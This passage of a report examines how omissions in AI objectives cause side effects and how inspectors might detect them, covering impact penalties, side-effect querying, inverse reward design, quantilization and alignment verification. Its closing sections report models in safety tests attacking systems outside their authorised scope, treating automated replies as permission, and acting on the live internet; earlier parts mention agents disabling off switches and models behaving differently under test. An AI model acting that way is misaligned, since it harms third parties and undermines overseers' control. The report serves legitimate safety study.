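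The auxiliary goals needn't have anything to do with what people want. The work's abstract, reprinted in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated goals made the agents behave conservatively and effectively. This is encouraging for anyone worried about omissions, because a broken vase interferes with many possible goals, including ones that nobody chose with vases in mind. But the goals have to be about situations as the agent represents them, so if its representation doesn't distinguish an intact vase from a broken one, none of its goals will either, however many it has.

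Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in three small grid environments, with 20 runs for each combination of baseline and measure. Agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility with the preferred baseline avoided all three faults: taking the sushi, returning the vase to the belt, and pushing a box into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. However, the researchers chose β separately for each environment by trying eight values and keeping the one that performed best according to the designer's true preferences. The agent never saw those preferences, but the researchers needed them to set the penalty, and nobody has a formula for them in a real kitchen. The agents also had a perfect model of what inaction would lead to, and the exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of situations, which is impractical in anything much larger than a small grid.

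Some side effects are also the purpose of a task. The user drinks coffee to wake up, but her alertness isn't in the formula. If a penalty counts all changes, decaffeinated coffee will score better, because it earns the same ten points and leaves her as sleepy as before. Counting only losses would avoid this, but in Krakovna and colleagues' fourth environment, with inaction as the baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their own off switch, while agents penalized for all changes did not.

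In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) try to set β during use. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that score actions, such as smaller language models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for a proposed action and their scores for a cautious alternative. After each action, somebody or something reports a loss between 0 and 1, and the method adds a fixed multiple of (loss − target) to β. With a multiple of 1 and a target of 0.05, one complete failure raises β by 0.95, and 19 harmless actions bring it back down (this report's arithmetic). They prove that the average loss eventually stays at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

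That guarantee applies only to reported losses. If no one notices the slow leak behind the wall, the reported loss is zero and β falls. Since no single loss can exceed 1, a disaster counts no more than any other complete failure. The inspector no longer has to choose β, but she has to know that the reports would include harms nobody listed.

### Asking about what the plan would change

A robot that isn't sure whether it may change something could ask. It needs permission only for changes it has a reason to make, so it can avoid asking about everything, which would take too long. Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh used this idea in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects* (2018). Their agent knows its task and models its environment as a set of separate attributes. It knows it may change some of these and treats changing the rest as forbidden until the user gives permission.

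To find which attributes are worth asking about, the agent first plans as if it could change anything, and notes which unlisted attributes the best plan would alter. It then forbids those changes in various combinations, plans again each time, and notes any other unlisted attributes the new plans would alter. It stops when no combination of prohibitions leads to a plan that alters anything new. The remaining attributes cannot affect its choice of plan, so it never has to ask about them.

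The kitchen has twenty yes-or-no attributes, fifteen of them unlisted. With no restrictions, the robot's best plan goes through the vase and scores 7. If it may not break the vase, its best plan crosses the rug with dirty wheels and scores 6.5. If it may not dirty the rug either, it takes the detour, which changes nothing unlisted and scores 6. If only dirtying the rug is forbidden, it goes through the vase again. After these four rounds of planning, the robot has found that only two of the fifteen unlisted attributes are relevant, so the user can ignore the other thirteen.

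If she has time to answer only one question, the robot asks the one that limits its regret, which is the number of points it could miss by not knowing the rest.

| Question | If she says yes | If she says no | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| May I break the vase? | Takes the short route for 7, regret 0 | Takes the detour for 6, could have had 6.5 | 0.5 |
| May I dirty the rug? | Crosses the rug for 6.5, could have had 7 | Takes the detour for 6, could have had 7 | 1 |

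It therefore asks about the vase (author's own example). Whatever she answers, it will not break or dirty anything without permission.

This default comes closest to letting an inspector ignore what the specification leaves out. An inspector who assumed that values add up needed fifteen comparisons for this kitchen, and one who assumed nothing needed millions. With this default, two questions are enough, and the user doesn't have to think of the vase herself because the robot brings it up.

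The saving shrinks as the system becomes more capable, because it has more ways to do its task and more things it could disturb. In the worst case, each relevant attribute doubles the number of planning rounds, so ten attributes could require 1,024 rounds. The user's answers may also depend on one another. For example, she might allow the robot to wet the floor or to let the child into the kitchen, but not both.

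The model's contents matter even more. Krakovna and colleagues call the approach promising but not general, because it relies on a given set of attributes. If the model has no attribute for the vase, the robot won't ask about it and will go straight through. If the model is very detailed, every plan changes thousands of attributes, including the positions of crumbs, and the user will soon say yes without reading the questions. And since the robot asks only about changes, it won't ask whether the user is fasting. An inspector who relies on this default has to verify that the model represents everything important that the robot could alter, at a level of detail that people can answer questions about.

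Stuart Armstrong doubts that asking will work for very capable systems. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls it "more of a practical stopgap for current systems". He thinks a harder problem is making sure the right answer is among the possibilities the system considers before it asks.

### Treating the specification as evidence

A designer who writes a formula usually has particular circumstances in mind, and a system could take those into account. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her formula doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the formula literally drives through lava if that is the shortest route.

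Their robot treats the formula as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she was more likely to write a formula the better its results would be, by her true values, in the environment she designed it for. The robot can then work backwards from the formula she wrote to the values she might have. In simplified form, the probability that her true weights are w is proportional to

P(w) × exp(a × w·φ) / Z(w).

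P(w) is the probability the robot gave those weights before it saw the formula. The vector φ records what the formula leads the robot to do in Alice's environment, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, so w·φ is how good that behaviour is if her true weights are w. The number a measures how reliably she writes good formulas. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every formula she might have written, and dividing by it stops the robot from favouring weights that make all behaviour look good.

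Alice's environment contains no lava, so the robot would cross zero squares of it under any formula she could have written. The weight on lava is always multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the calculation. The robot therefore learns about grass from Alice's formula but nothing about lava. It can infer from her omission only that she didn't have to think about lava, not that she doesn't mind it.

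The robot may still cross the lava even if it accounts for its uncertainty about the lava's value. Suppose reaching the target earns 20 points and each step loses the robot one point. The direct path takes four steps and crosses two squares of lava, while the way around takes eight. The robot treats −10, 0 and 10 points as equally likely values for a square of lava.

| Value of a square of lava | Direct path | Way round |
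|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 12 |
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 36 | 12 |
| Average | 16 | 12 |
| Worst case | −4 | 12 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the direct path, as the literal robot would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have their robot choose the path with the best worst case, which takes it on a detour (author's own numbers).

They tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also had 5 per cent lava. In the easier experiments, the robot had an indicator for lava whose weight Alice had never needed to set. In the harder ones, it had only 50 numbers describing each square, which followed a different pattern for each type of terrain. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one in both sets of experiments. Avoiding lava was harder when a program first classified each square as dirt,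 grass or target, because the program sometimes mistook lava for the target.

The experiments without an indicator matter most here because they show a system avoiding a harm that nobody had named. The robot avoided the lava because it looked different from everything in Alice's environment, but this worked only because the robot's candidate functions could express that difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably none of its candidates would represent Alice's values well.

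The method also assumes that Alice's formula is good in the environment where she designed it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states the assumption as the designer approximately solving the design problem in the training environment. Suppose Alice had tested the coffee robot in a kitchen with a vase on the shortest route and hadn't noticed the robot break it. The robot would conclude that she probably doesn't mind broken vases, since she chose a formula that leads to them. Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection.

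So the inspector has to find out what the design environment contained and whether its results were really acceptable. That is easier than listing everything people value, because a test kitchen is a particular room that she can visit. She can also have designers work in several kitchens. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward function for each environment and treats each function as an observation of the true reward. A kitchen with a vase and another with a toddler would then each provide evidence that the other lacks.

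Caution can also make a robot miss good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The worst case also depends on the baseline the robot compares each path with. If the designers happen to describe one option entirely with zeros, every candidate function gives it a score of zero, and the robot chooses it unless the alternative scores above zero under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines, and typical behaviour in the training environment worked best. They suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training maps. Choosing a baseline is therefore a problem for this method as well as for impact penalties.

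The world also always has some new feature. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, gave the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that reaches a new length almost every day. A system could in principle consider the possibility that people's values reverse once the record reaches a certain length. Caution wouldn't help, because the two possibilities are exact opposites and no action is good under both. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such reversals unless it has some evidence for them, and that people can easily tell which new features are irrelevant. He is probably right about the blockchain, but this means that the system needs some human judgement about what could matter before it starts, and the inspector has to check that judgement too.

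### Optimising less

Another default, which doesn't refer to unlisted attributes, is to search less hard for the highest score, because omissions do most harm when a system searches hard. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, starts from a base distribution of plans, such as the things a person might do if asked to make coffee. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. When q is 1, it copies the base distribution. As q gets smaller, it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring plan.

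The main advantage of quantilization is that it limits the expected harm of every kind, including kinds that nobody has thought of. Choosing from the best tenth of plans makes any particular plan at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is also at most ten times as large. More generally, choosing from the best fraction q of plans multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q.

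Suppose the scores of ordinary plans are spread evenly between 0 and 8, and one plan in 10,000 gets the top score by destroying an heirloom worth 20 points. The table shows how a quantilizer would do on average (author's arithmetic).

| Fraction, q | Average score | Chance of losing the heirloom | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.01% | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 0.1% | 7.6 |
| 0.01 | 7.96 | 1% | 7.8 |
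| 0.001 | 8.0 | 10% | 6.0 |
| 0.0001 | 8.0 | 100% | −12.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold reduction in q, and nearly all the danger comes from the last two. Only somebody who knows about the heirloom can see this, because the average score keeps rising all the way down the table.

The inspector has to verify that the base distribution is rarely harmful. She may be able to do this without naming the harms, for instance by checking how often people regret the way an ordinary person makes coffee. She also needs to count how often the system chooses. At a q of 0.01, she should expect a thousand deliveries to destroy ten heirlooms. If the robot makes three choices in a row during one delivery, each from the best hundredth, a particular sequence of choices can become a million times as likely as in the base distribution. The guarantee also offers little assurance for a task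 that people have never done, because there is no ordinary behaviour to start from.

Marklund and colleagues, whose information bound suggested that designers of very capable systems might have to specify a prohibitive amount, also prove a more hopeful result about limited optimisation. Their system starts from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the designer's values or the environment. It then chooses probabilities for these policies that maximise

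λ × expected score − distance from the starting probabilities.

The distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ is the pressure to optimise. The solution is the exponential weighting from Cross and colleagues' model, with λ in place of k.

According to their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, even a very small amount of information about the designer's values can be useful. However few bits the objective is limited to, some objective within that limit, applied at some level of pressure, does better on average than the starting policies. The only condition is that there is a chance that some of those policies are really better than others.

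Suppose the system starts with ten thousand equally likely policies. Five thousand do nothing, 4,999 bring coffee by the detour for 6 points, and one scores 8 but has a true value of −12. With no pressure, the average true value is 3.0. It rises to about 6.0 when λ is 1, but falls to −8.7 when λ is 5 (author's own arithmetic).

The theorem shows that a good combination exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a designer will find it. Her own objective may not be the one that works, and she can't tell from the score when λ is too high. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to how it behaved before the final stage of training, and by stopping training early. Both techniques also limit what the system can achieve, which is a serious drawback if people want it to do things that nobody has done before.

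### Revising as you go

A designer can also start with an incomplete list and change it when things go wrong, which is how most people manage most machines. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals, then either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off.

Without further assumptions, this doesn't help at all. The robot might still ruin something unlisted for a tiny gain between two inspections, so the best the person can guarantee is to lose nothing, by switching the robot off at once (their Proposition 3).

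The result improves if the system wastes nothing that it takes from unlisted attributes. Their Theorem 3, the earlier result about small steps, then guarantees that small gains in the proxy are also gains in utility. The designer can take a series of such steps if she revises the list before each one to contain the attributes she currently cares about most. In the content-recommendation example, she starts by listing revenue and engagement. If the system takes equally from diversity and well-being, it reaches the best state, in which all four are 5. If it takes only from diversity, the guarantee stops applying when revenue, engagement and diversity are all about 4.1, because no two attributes then stand out as the ones she cares about most. At that point well-being is still 7 and utility is 19.4 (author's own arithmetic).

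The guarantee also holds only if the robot moves slowly enough to stay within the region where gains are real until the next inspection. If that region extends two units from the present state and the designer inspects once a week, the robot may move at most two units a week. A robot that works seven times as fast needs a daily inspection. The designer must also be able to revise the proxy or use the off switch, so the robot must not interfere with either.

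Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine revision with the first default, so the robot keeps everything unlisted constant between inspections. In each round, the designer lists the attribute she would gain most by increasing (the one with the highest sensitivity) and the attribute she would lose least by reducing (the one with the lowest). Proposition 5 shows that this process leads to an optimal state.

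The content example takes two rounds. From (1, 1, 7, 7), she lists revenue and diversity, and the system moves both to 5, raising utility from 16 to 18. She then lists engagement and well-being, and the system moves those to 5, raising utility to 20 (author's own arithmetic). Keeping diversity and well-being constant had achieved nothing because the system needed to take resources from them. Listing them in turn lets it do so, but only while the loss is being counted.

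No list in this process has to be complete, but to choose each list the designer still has to rank the attributes it will leave out. She left well-being off the original list because it was hard to measure, and she can't begin the second round until she has measured it.

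## What passing a test of the finished system shows

After checking the list, searching for omissions and choosing a default, an inspector can also test how the finished system behaves. In an encouraging theoretical result, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) prove in *Value Alignment Verification* that, under certain assumptions, a few questions can establish with certainty that a robot will do what its user wants. They compare this to a driving test because the same short exam works for any robot.

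### The exam

They define a robot as aligned with its user in a given environment if every action it chooses there is best according to her reward function. They assume the robot is rational, meaning it always picks the action with the highest total reward according to its own reward function. They also assume both reward functions are weighted sums of the same attributes, though the weights may differ.

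For each situation, the tester takes an action that is best for the user and one that isn't. She works out how much of each attribute would follow from each action if the robot then did what was best for the user. Subtracting the second set of totals from the first gives a row of numbers, and the rows together form a matrix, Δ. A robot with weights w′ passes if

Δw′ > 0,

which means that multiplying each row by the robot's weights gives a positive number. The weights that pass form a region with flat sides, which Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope.

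Suppose the coffee robot's attributes are coffee delivered, minutes taken and vases broken, and the user's weights are 10, −1 and −20. The detour produces (1, 4, 0), the short route (1, 3, 1) and staying put (0, 0, 0). The user prefers the detour, so the matrix has two rows:

detour − short route = (0, 1, −1)

detour − staying put = (1, 4, 0)

A robot with weights of 10, −1 and −0.5 gets −0.5 on the first row and fails. A robot with weights of 10, −1 and −2 gets 1 and 6, so it passes (author's own example). Its penalty for the vase is a tenth of what it should be, but this doesn't change its route in this kitchen.

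A result of zero isn't enough to pass, because a robot whose weights are all zero gets zero on every row. That robot is indifferent to everything, so it might take the detour or do something else. The exam can also fail an aligned robot. If the user has two equally good options, a robot that always takes one and dislikes the other may get a negative number on some row.

The tester can work out the weights without seeing them if the robot can report how rewarding it finds particular situations. She needs at most one report per attribute. She can also ask which of two courses of events it prefers. Brown and colleagues use such questions on a small map of an island, where the robot gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses one for each ordinary square it crosses and loses 50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot there. The first checks that it prefers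 reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary squares, and the second checks that it prefers crossing ordinary squares to crossing water.

These guarantees do not hold if the tester can only watch what the robot does and knows nothing about how it chooses. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment in this case, because the robot may be choosing at random. For example, a robot that takes the wrong route one time in ten has a 12 per cent chance of taking the right route twenty times in a row (author's arithmetic).

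### Six questions about driving

Brown and colleagues also tried the method in a driving simulator, where the tester has no written reward function and the exam must be built from her preferences between pairs of drives. In the main experiments, a program with a hidden reward function stood in for the tester. The researchers collected its preferences, then removed duplicate questions, questions where the two drives differed too little in value, and questions whose answers followed from the others. One of the exams that classified every candidate correctly used only six of the original 100 questions.

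The researchers counted a candidate as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward function on every sufficiently clear question from a pool of more than a thousand. Perfect accuracy therefore means that six answers predicted agreement on many more questions of the same kind, about the same attributes. This lets the tester ask far fewer questions, but it isn't independent evidence that the attributes were the right ones.

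In a pilot study using the researchers' own preferences, the best exam was right 72 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because the researchers had tried to make about half the candidates aligned. They judged each candidate by looking at a drive that was ideal by the candidate's standards and deciding whether the drive looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it doesn't reveal how a candidate would behave in situations that a sensible driver rarely gets into.

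Questions taken from people's preferences can also be too strict. Someone might ask the coffee robot whether it would rather break the vase or ruin the rug, although it would do neither if the detour were open. A robot that answered wrongly would fail the exam even if it always took the detour.

Brown and colleagues say their "biggest assumption" is that the person and the robot share the same attributes. They defend it partly by citing work by Bobu and others on robots that learn missing attributes, though those robots detect an omission only when somebody corrects them. They also suggest that an exam could be useful even if the attributes match imperfectly. They see a hint of this in the pilot study, because the people in it judged what they saw on a screen.

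### Attributes that never vary

Sharing an attribute isn't enough if the test never changes it. Suppose the test kitchen has no vase, and the short route still takes three minutes and the detour four. The user now prefers the short route, and the rows are

short route − detour = (0, −1, 0)

short route − staying put = (1, 3, 0).

The third column contains only zeros, so the robot's weight on broken vases doesn't affect any row. A robot with a weight of −20 and one with a weight of +1,000 both pass, even though the second would go out of its way to break any vase it saw.

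The same happens with any attribute that has a constant value, c, throughout the test environment. Brown and colleagues add up attributes over time, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later moments count for less. Whatever the robot does, the attribute's total is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

Each entry in its column is the difference between two such totals, which is zero. Any weight on the attribute therefore passes (author's derivation).

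This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees alignment only in the environment the exam covers. In a kitchen without vases, a robot that would protect vases behaves the same as one that would smash them. Brown and colleagues drop any attribute whose values are a combination of the others', because this doesn't change the verdict on any robot in that environment.

Attributes that always vary together cause a similar problem. If breakages and loud noises always occur together in the test kitchen, their columns are identical, and the test checks only the sum of their weights. A robot that gives weight to the noise but none to the damage can therefore pass.

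An inspector can look for attributes whose columns contain only zeros and add environments in which those attributes vary. Brown and colleagues suggest combining the rows from several environments into one exam. The table, based on the author's own arithmetic, shows what a test in each of four kitchens would show about a robot whose weights on coffee and time are already right.

| Test kitchen | What the user wants | Vase penalties that pass |
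|---|---|---|
| No vase | The short route | Any, including a reward for breaking vases |
| Vase, four-minute detour | The detour | More than 1 point |
| Vase, six-minute detour | The detour | More than 3 points |
| Vase, no detour | Staying put | More than 7 points |

The robot with a penalty of 2 points passes in the second kitchen but would break the vase in the third. Testing in more kitchens makes the exam stricter, but only for attributes that somebody has listed. An unlisted attribute has no column, so the inspector cannot tell from the matrix that her test kitchens never varied it, just as nothing alerted the designer who had never needed to think about lava.

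### Two questions about every situation

Brown and colleagues' second theorem does not need the list of attributes. The user's reward function can assign any number to each state, or distinct situation in the model. A two-question exam then verifies that a rational robot is approximately aligned in every environment with the same states and true rewards, even if the available actions and their effects differ.

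The tester rescales the rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. She then builds two environments in which the robot, in any other state, can either stay there forever or take a gamble between the best state and the worst. The chance of getting the best state is slightly lower than the current state's value in one environment, so the robot should stay, and slightly higher in the other, so it should gamble.

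Suppose the user rates a kitchen with a broken vase at 0.7, on a scale where a kitchen on fire is 0 and a perfect morning is 1. With a tolerance of 0.05, the robot should keep the broken vase rather than accept a 65 per cent chance of the perfect morning and a 35 per cent chance of the fire, but it should accept the gamble if the chance of the perfect morning rises to 75 per cent. A robot that rates the broken vase at 0.9 would refuse both gambles and fail. A robot whose reward function omits the vase would also refuse both, because it would rate this kitchen as highly as the perfect morning. The test can therefore detect something missing from the robot's reward function, provided the tester has not overlooked it too.

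The answer to each of the two questions is the robot's entire policy, meaning its choice in every state. Together, the two policies contain 796 choices for the office robot with 400 possible situations, and 2,097,148 for the kitchen with twenty yes-or-no attributes (author's own arithmetic).

The tester also needs enough control over the environment to put the robot in any state, hold it there, and connect that state to both the best and the worst states. Brown and colleagues call such a tester omnipotent. A simulator could give her this control over a small world, but no household will agree to gambles that could set its kitchen on fire.

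She also has to know the value of every state beforehand, because she uses these values to set the odds. The required precision depends on how much loss she will accept. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stayed in the best state forever would collect 100 points. Under the theorem, the robot's reward for each state must be within 0.005 of the user's to keep its loss below one point (author's own arithmetic).

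The exam therefore verifies a robot against the tester's existing standard but doesn't show that the standard is complete. If the states record whether the vase is broken but not whether a flatmate has a nut allergy, the tester will assign the same value to kitchens that really differ. A robot that agrees with her will pass but may still endanger the flatmate.

The theorem also assumes that the robot has one fixed reward function and that it reveals the choices it would really make. A robot that behaved differently because it recognised the test would not meet the second assumption.

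### Rare disagreements

Most testers can't ask about every situation, so they test a sample to estimate how often the system goes wrong. Cross and colleagues examine what a low rate of disagreement can guarantee. In the simpler of their two models of sampling, the world has a finite number of states, and people and the system each give every state a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the two disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. The system's values count as catastrophic if optimising them without limit, whatever the method, lowers true value to that of the worst state.

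One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Each train can go straight or turn, and if both turn, they crash.

| Trains | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system is right about three of the four states, but a strong optimiser would cause a crash every time. A tester who checked three different states at random would have a one in four chance of missing the state the system gets wrong. If a junction had twenty on/off switches and only one bad combination, a thousand random tests would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it (author's own arithmetic).

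Theorem 4.1 generalises the example. If people don't value every state equally and consider none of them perfect, then a catastrophic system can satisfy the guarantee whenever β is at least one divided by the number of states. The guarantee therefore rules out catastrophe only if it permits no disagreement.

The threshold is higher when people consider some states perfect, because a catastrophic system has to be wrong about all of those too. If both trains going straight were worth 1 to people, it would have to misjudge two of the four states. This is partly a matter of definition. A system that gave a value of 1 to both the perfect state and the crash might choose either, but Cross and colleagues would not call it catastrophic, because some methods of optimisation would avoid the crash.

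Their second model has a continuous world whose dimensions each run from 0 to 1. Values also vary continuously, from 0 in the worst state to 1 in the best. Testers draw states at random and tolerate differences of up to α. Training guarantees that larger differences occur with probability below β. By Theorem 5.1, a catastrophic system satisfying this guarantee always exists, however small α and β are and whatever people's true values are.

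To prove it, Cross and colleagues start with the true values and compress the extremes slightly, within the tolerance, so that every state is worth more than 0 and less than 1. They then add a spike that rises to 1 at the worst state and a dip that falls to 0 at some other state, both narrow enough that the chance of a test landing on either is below β. The worst state is now the only one that the system values at 1, so increasingly strong optimisation leads towards it.

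The spike must have low probability, but it can still be wide. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, a ball of radius 0.45 at the centre spans nine tenths of the cube's width in every dimension but fills less than 0.09 per cent of its volume (author's own arithmetic). A tester who samples uniformly would land in the ball less than once in a thousand tries on average.

The theorem depends on testers drawing states from a spread-out distribution. If there is a single worst state and they test that one, a system that passes agrees with people about it and so can't be fully catastrophic. But the system may still favor a state that is almost as bad, and someone has to know which state is worst to run this test.

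Cross and colleagues caution that the system in their proof is "not particularly natural", and they expect most natural systems that satisfy a strict guarantee to be well aligned. A system that understood railways perfectly but valued one particular crash would be a strange result of training. But omissions can produce rare disagreements in a much more ordinary way. A coffee formula that omits fasting matches the user's preferences on nearly every morning of the year and is badly wrong on the morning of her operation. A formula that omits oxygen gives sensible scores in every kitchen anyone has tested. These formulas are simpler than the correct ones, so expecting training to favour simple functions gives little reassurance about them.

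### What three thousand passes show

Suppose the coffee robot makes 3,000 test deliveries in randomly chosen kitchens and nobody finds anything wrong. If it failed on average once in 1,000 deliveries, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 5 per cent. The inspector can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 (all the arithmetic under this heading is the author's own).

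That may be good enough if the robot's later deliveries are like those in the test. But if it now chooses each plan by searching 10,000 independent options, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, the search will include ten flawed options on average. The probability that it includes at least one is above 99.99 per cent.

A robot that meets a flawed option may not choose it. If the flaw has no effect on the score, the robot picks a flawed option only about once in a thousand choices, as in the test. But if the flaw raises the score, for example because the robot saves time by damaging something unlisted, the option with the highest score is likely to be flawed. The inspector would need a failure rate of about one in a million to keep the chance of meeting any flaw in 10,000 options below 1 per cent, and it would take about three million passed tests to establish that rate.

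She can do better by testing the plans the robot chooses instead of random options. If it searches 10,000 options in each of 3,000 kitchens and she finds nothing wrong with any of its chosen plans, the limit of 0.1 per cent applies to the chosen plans. She should repeat the test if the robot later searches more widely or moves to different kitchens, since either change could lead it to choose kinds of plans she has not examined.

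The result also depends on what the graders notice. If they only compare each delivery with the formula, 3,000 passes provide no evidence about omissions. If they judge the whole kitchen, they may spot damage that nobody thought to list, but they could still miss a slow leak behind the wall. If graders notice only one in fifty harmful deliveries, 3,000 passes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 5 per cent.

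### Testing whether models stay within their authority

Developers and public institutes now test whether AI models stay within what they are authorised to do. These tests can reveal how a model treats matters that its instructions omit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that the company's staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope.

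Socket, a software security company, reports exact counts of 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra's count is about one flag per 1,600 tasks (author's own arithmetic). Astra improved on Sol overall but received more flags for searching for credentials.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, got a less favourable result from a different test. It put models in simulated security exercises and recorded whether they attacked software outside the scope of the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent. GPT-5.5, an older model tested on a smaller set, never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to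 block such attacks, and no live systems were involved.

Astra looked about twice as good as Sol in one simulation and more than four times as bad in the other. Both results can be right because the tests covered different situations and counted different things. A model that rarely oversteps its authority while fixing ordinary code may do so often when its task is to break into something. A commentary on the system card, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects strongly to broad claims about alignment based on counts from mundane tasks, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic. OpenAI added a note six days after publication acknowledging that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

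A test can justify stopping a release without establishing anything so general. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. This is useful evidence about sabotage in that role, but it doesn't show whether the same models would respect the limits of a security exercise.

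A single test of scope can cover many things that nobody named, which helps an inspector who worries about omissions. Someone lists what the agent may touch, and everything else is off limits by default. A grader with a good record of the agent's actions can fail a run because the agent touched something not on the list, without having predicted what it would touch or why that would be harmful. The test checks whether the agent obeys the default instead of checking the list of values.

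Astra didn't apply that default reliably even when AISI stated it explicitly. Help Net Security reports that AISI revised its instructions to confine the exercise to a list of local systems, but Astra occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets elsewhere. According to Eastern Eye, it sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. It also often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, so asking about unlisted matters protects people only if the system waits for a real answer.

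A model that always stayed within scope would pass a scope test but could still do harm. An agent with permission to edit a file can delete the one paragraph the file's owner needed, and a robot with permission to deliver coffee can deliver it to someone who is fasting.

AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, because a model that spots signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would elsewhere. Testers can also be mistaken about their own test environment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test of hacking ability in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network. A configuration error in the network had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

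AISI found that information about earlier incidents was valuable for assessing models, but said a full assessment would also require spotting failures that no earlier model had shown. It calls this an urgent and open technical question. It discovered one such failure in July, during a routine evaluation of hacking ability. In 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge, which AISI tried with several models, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.
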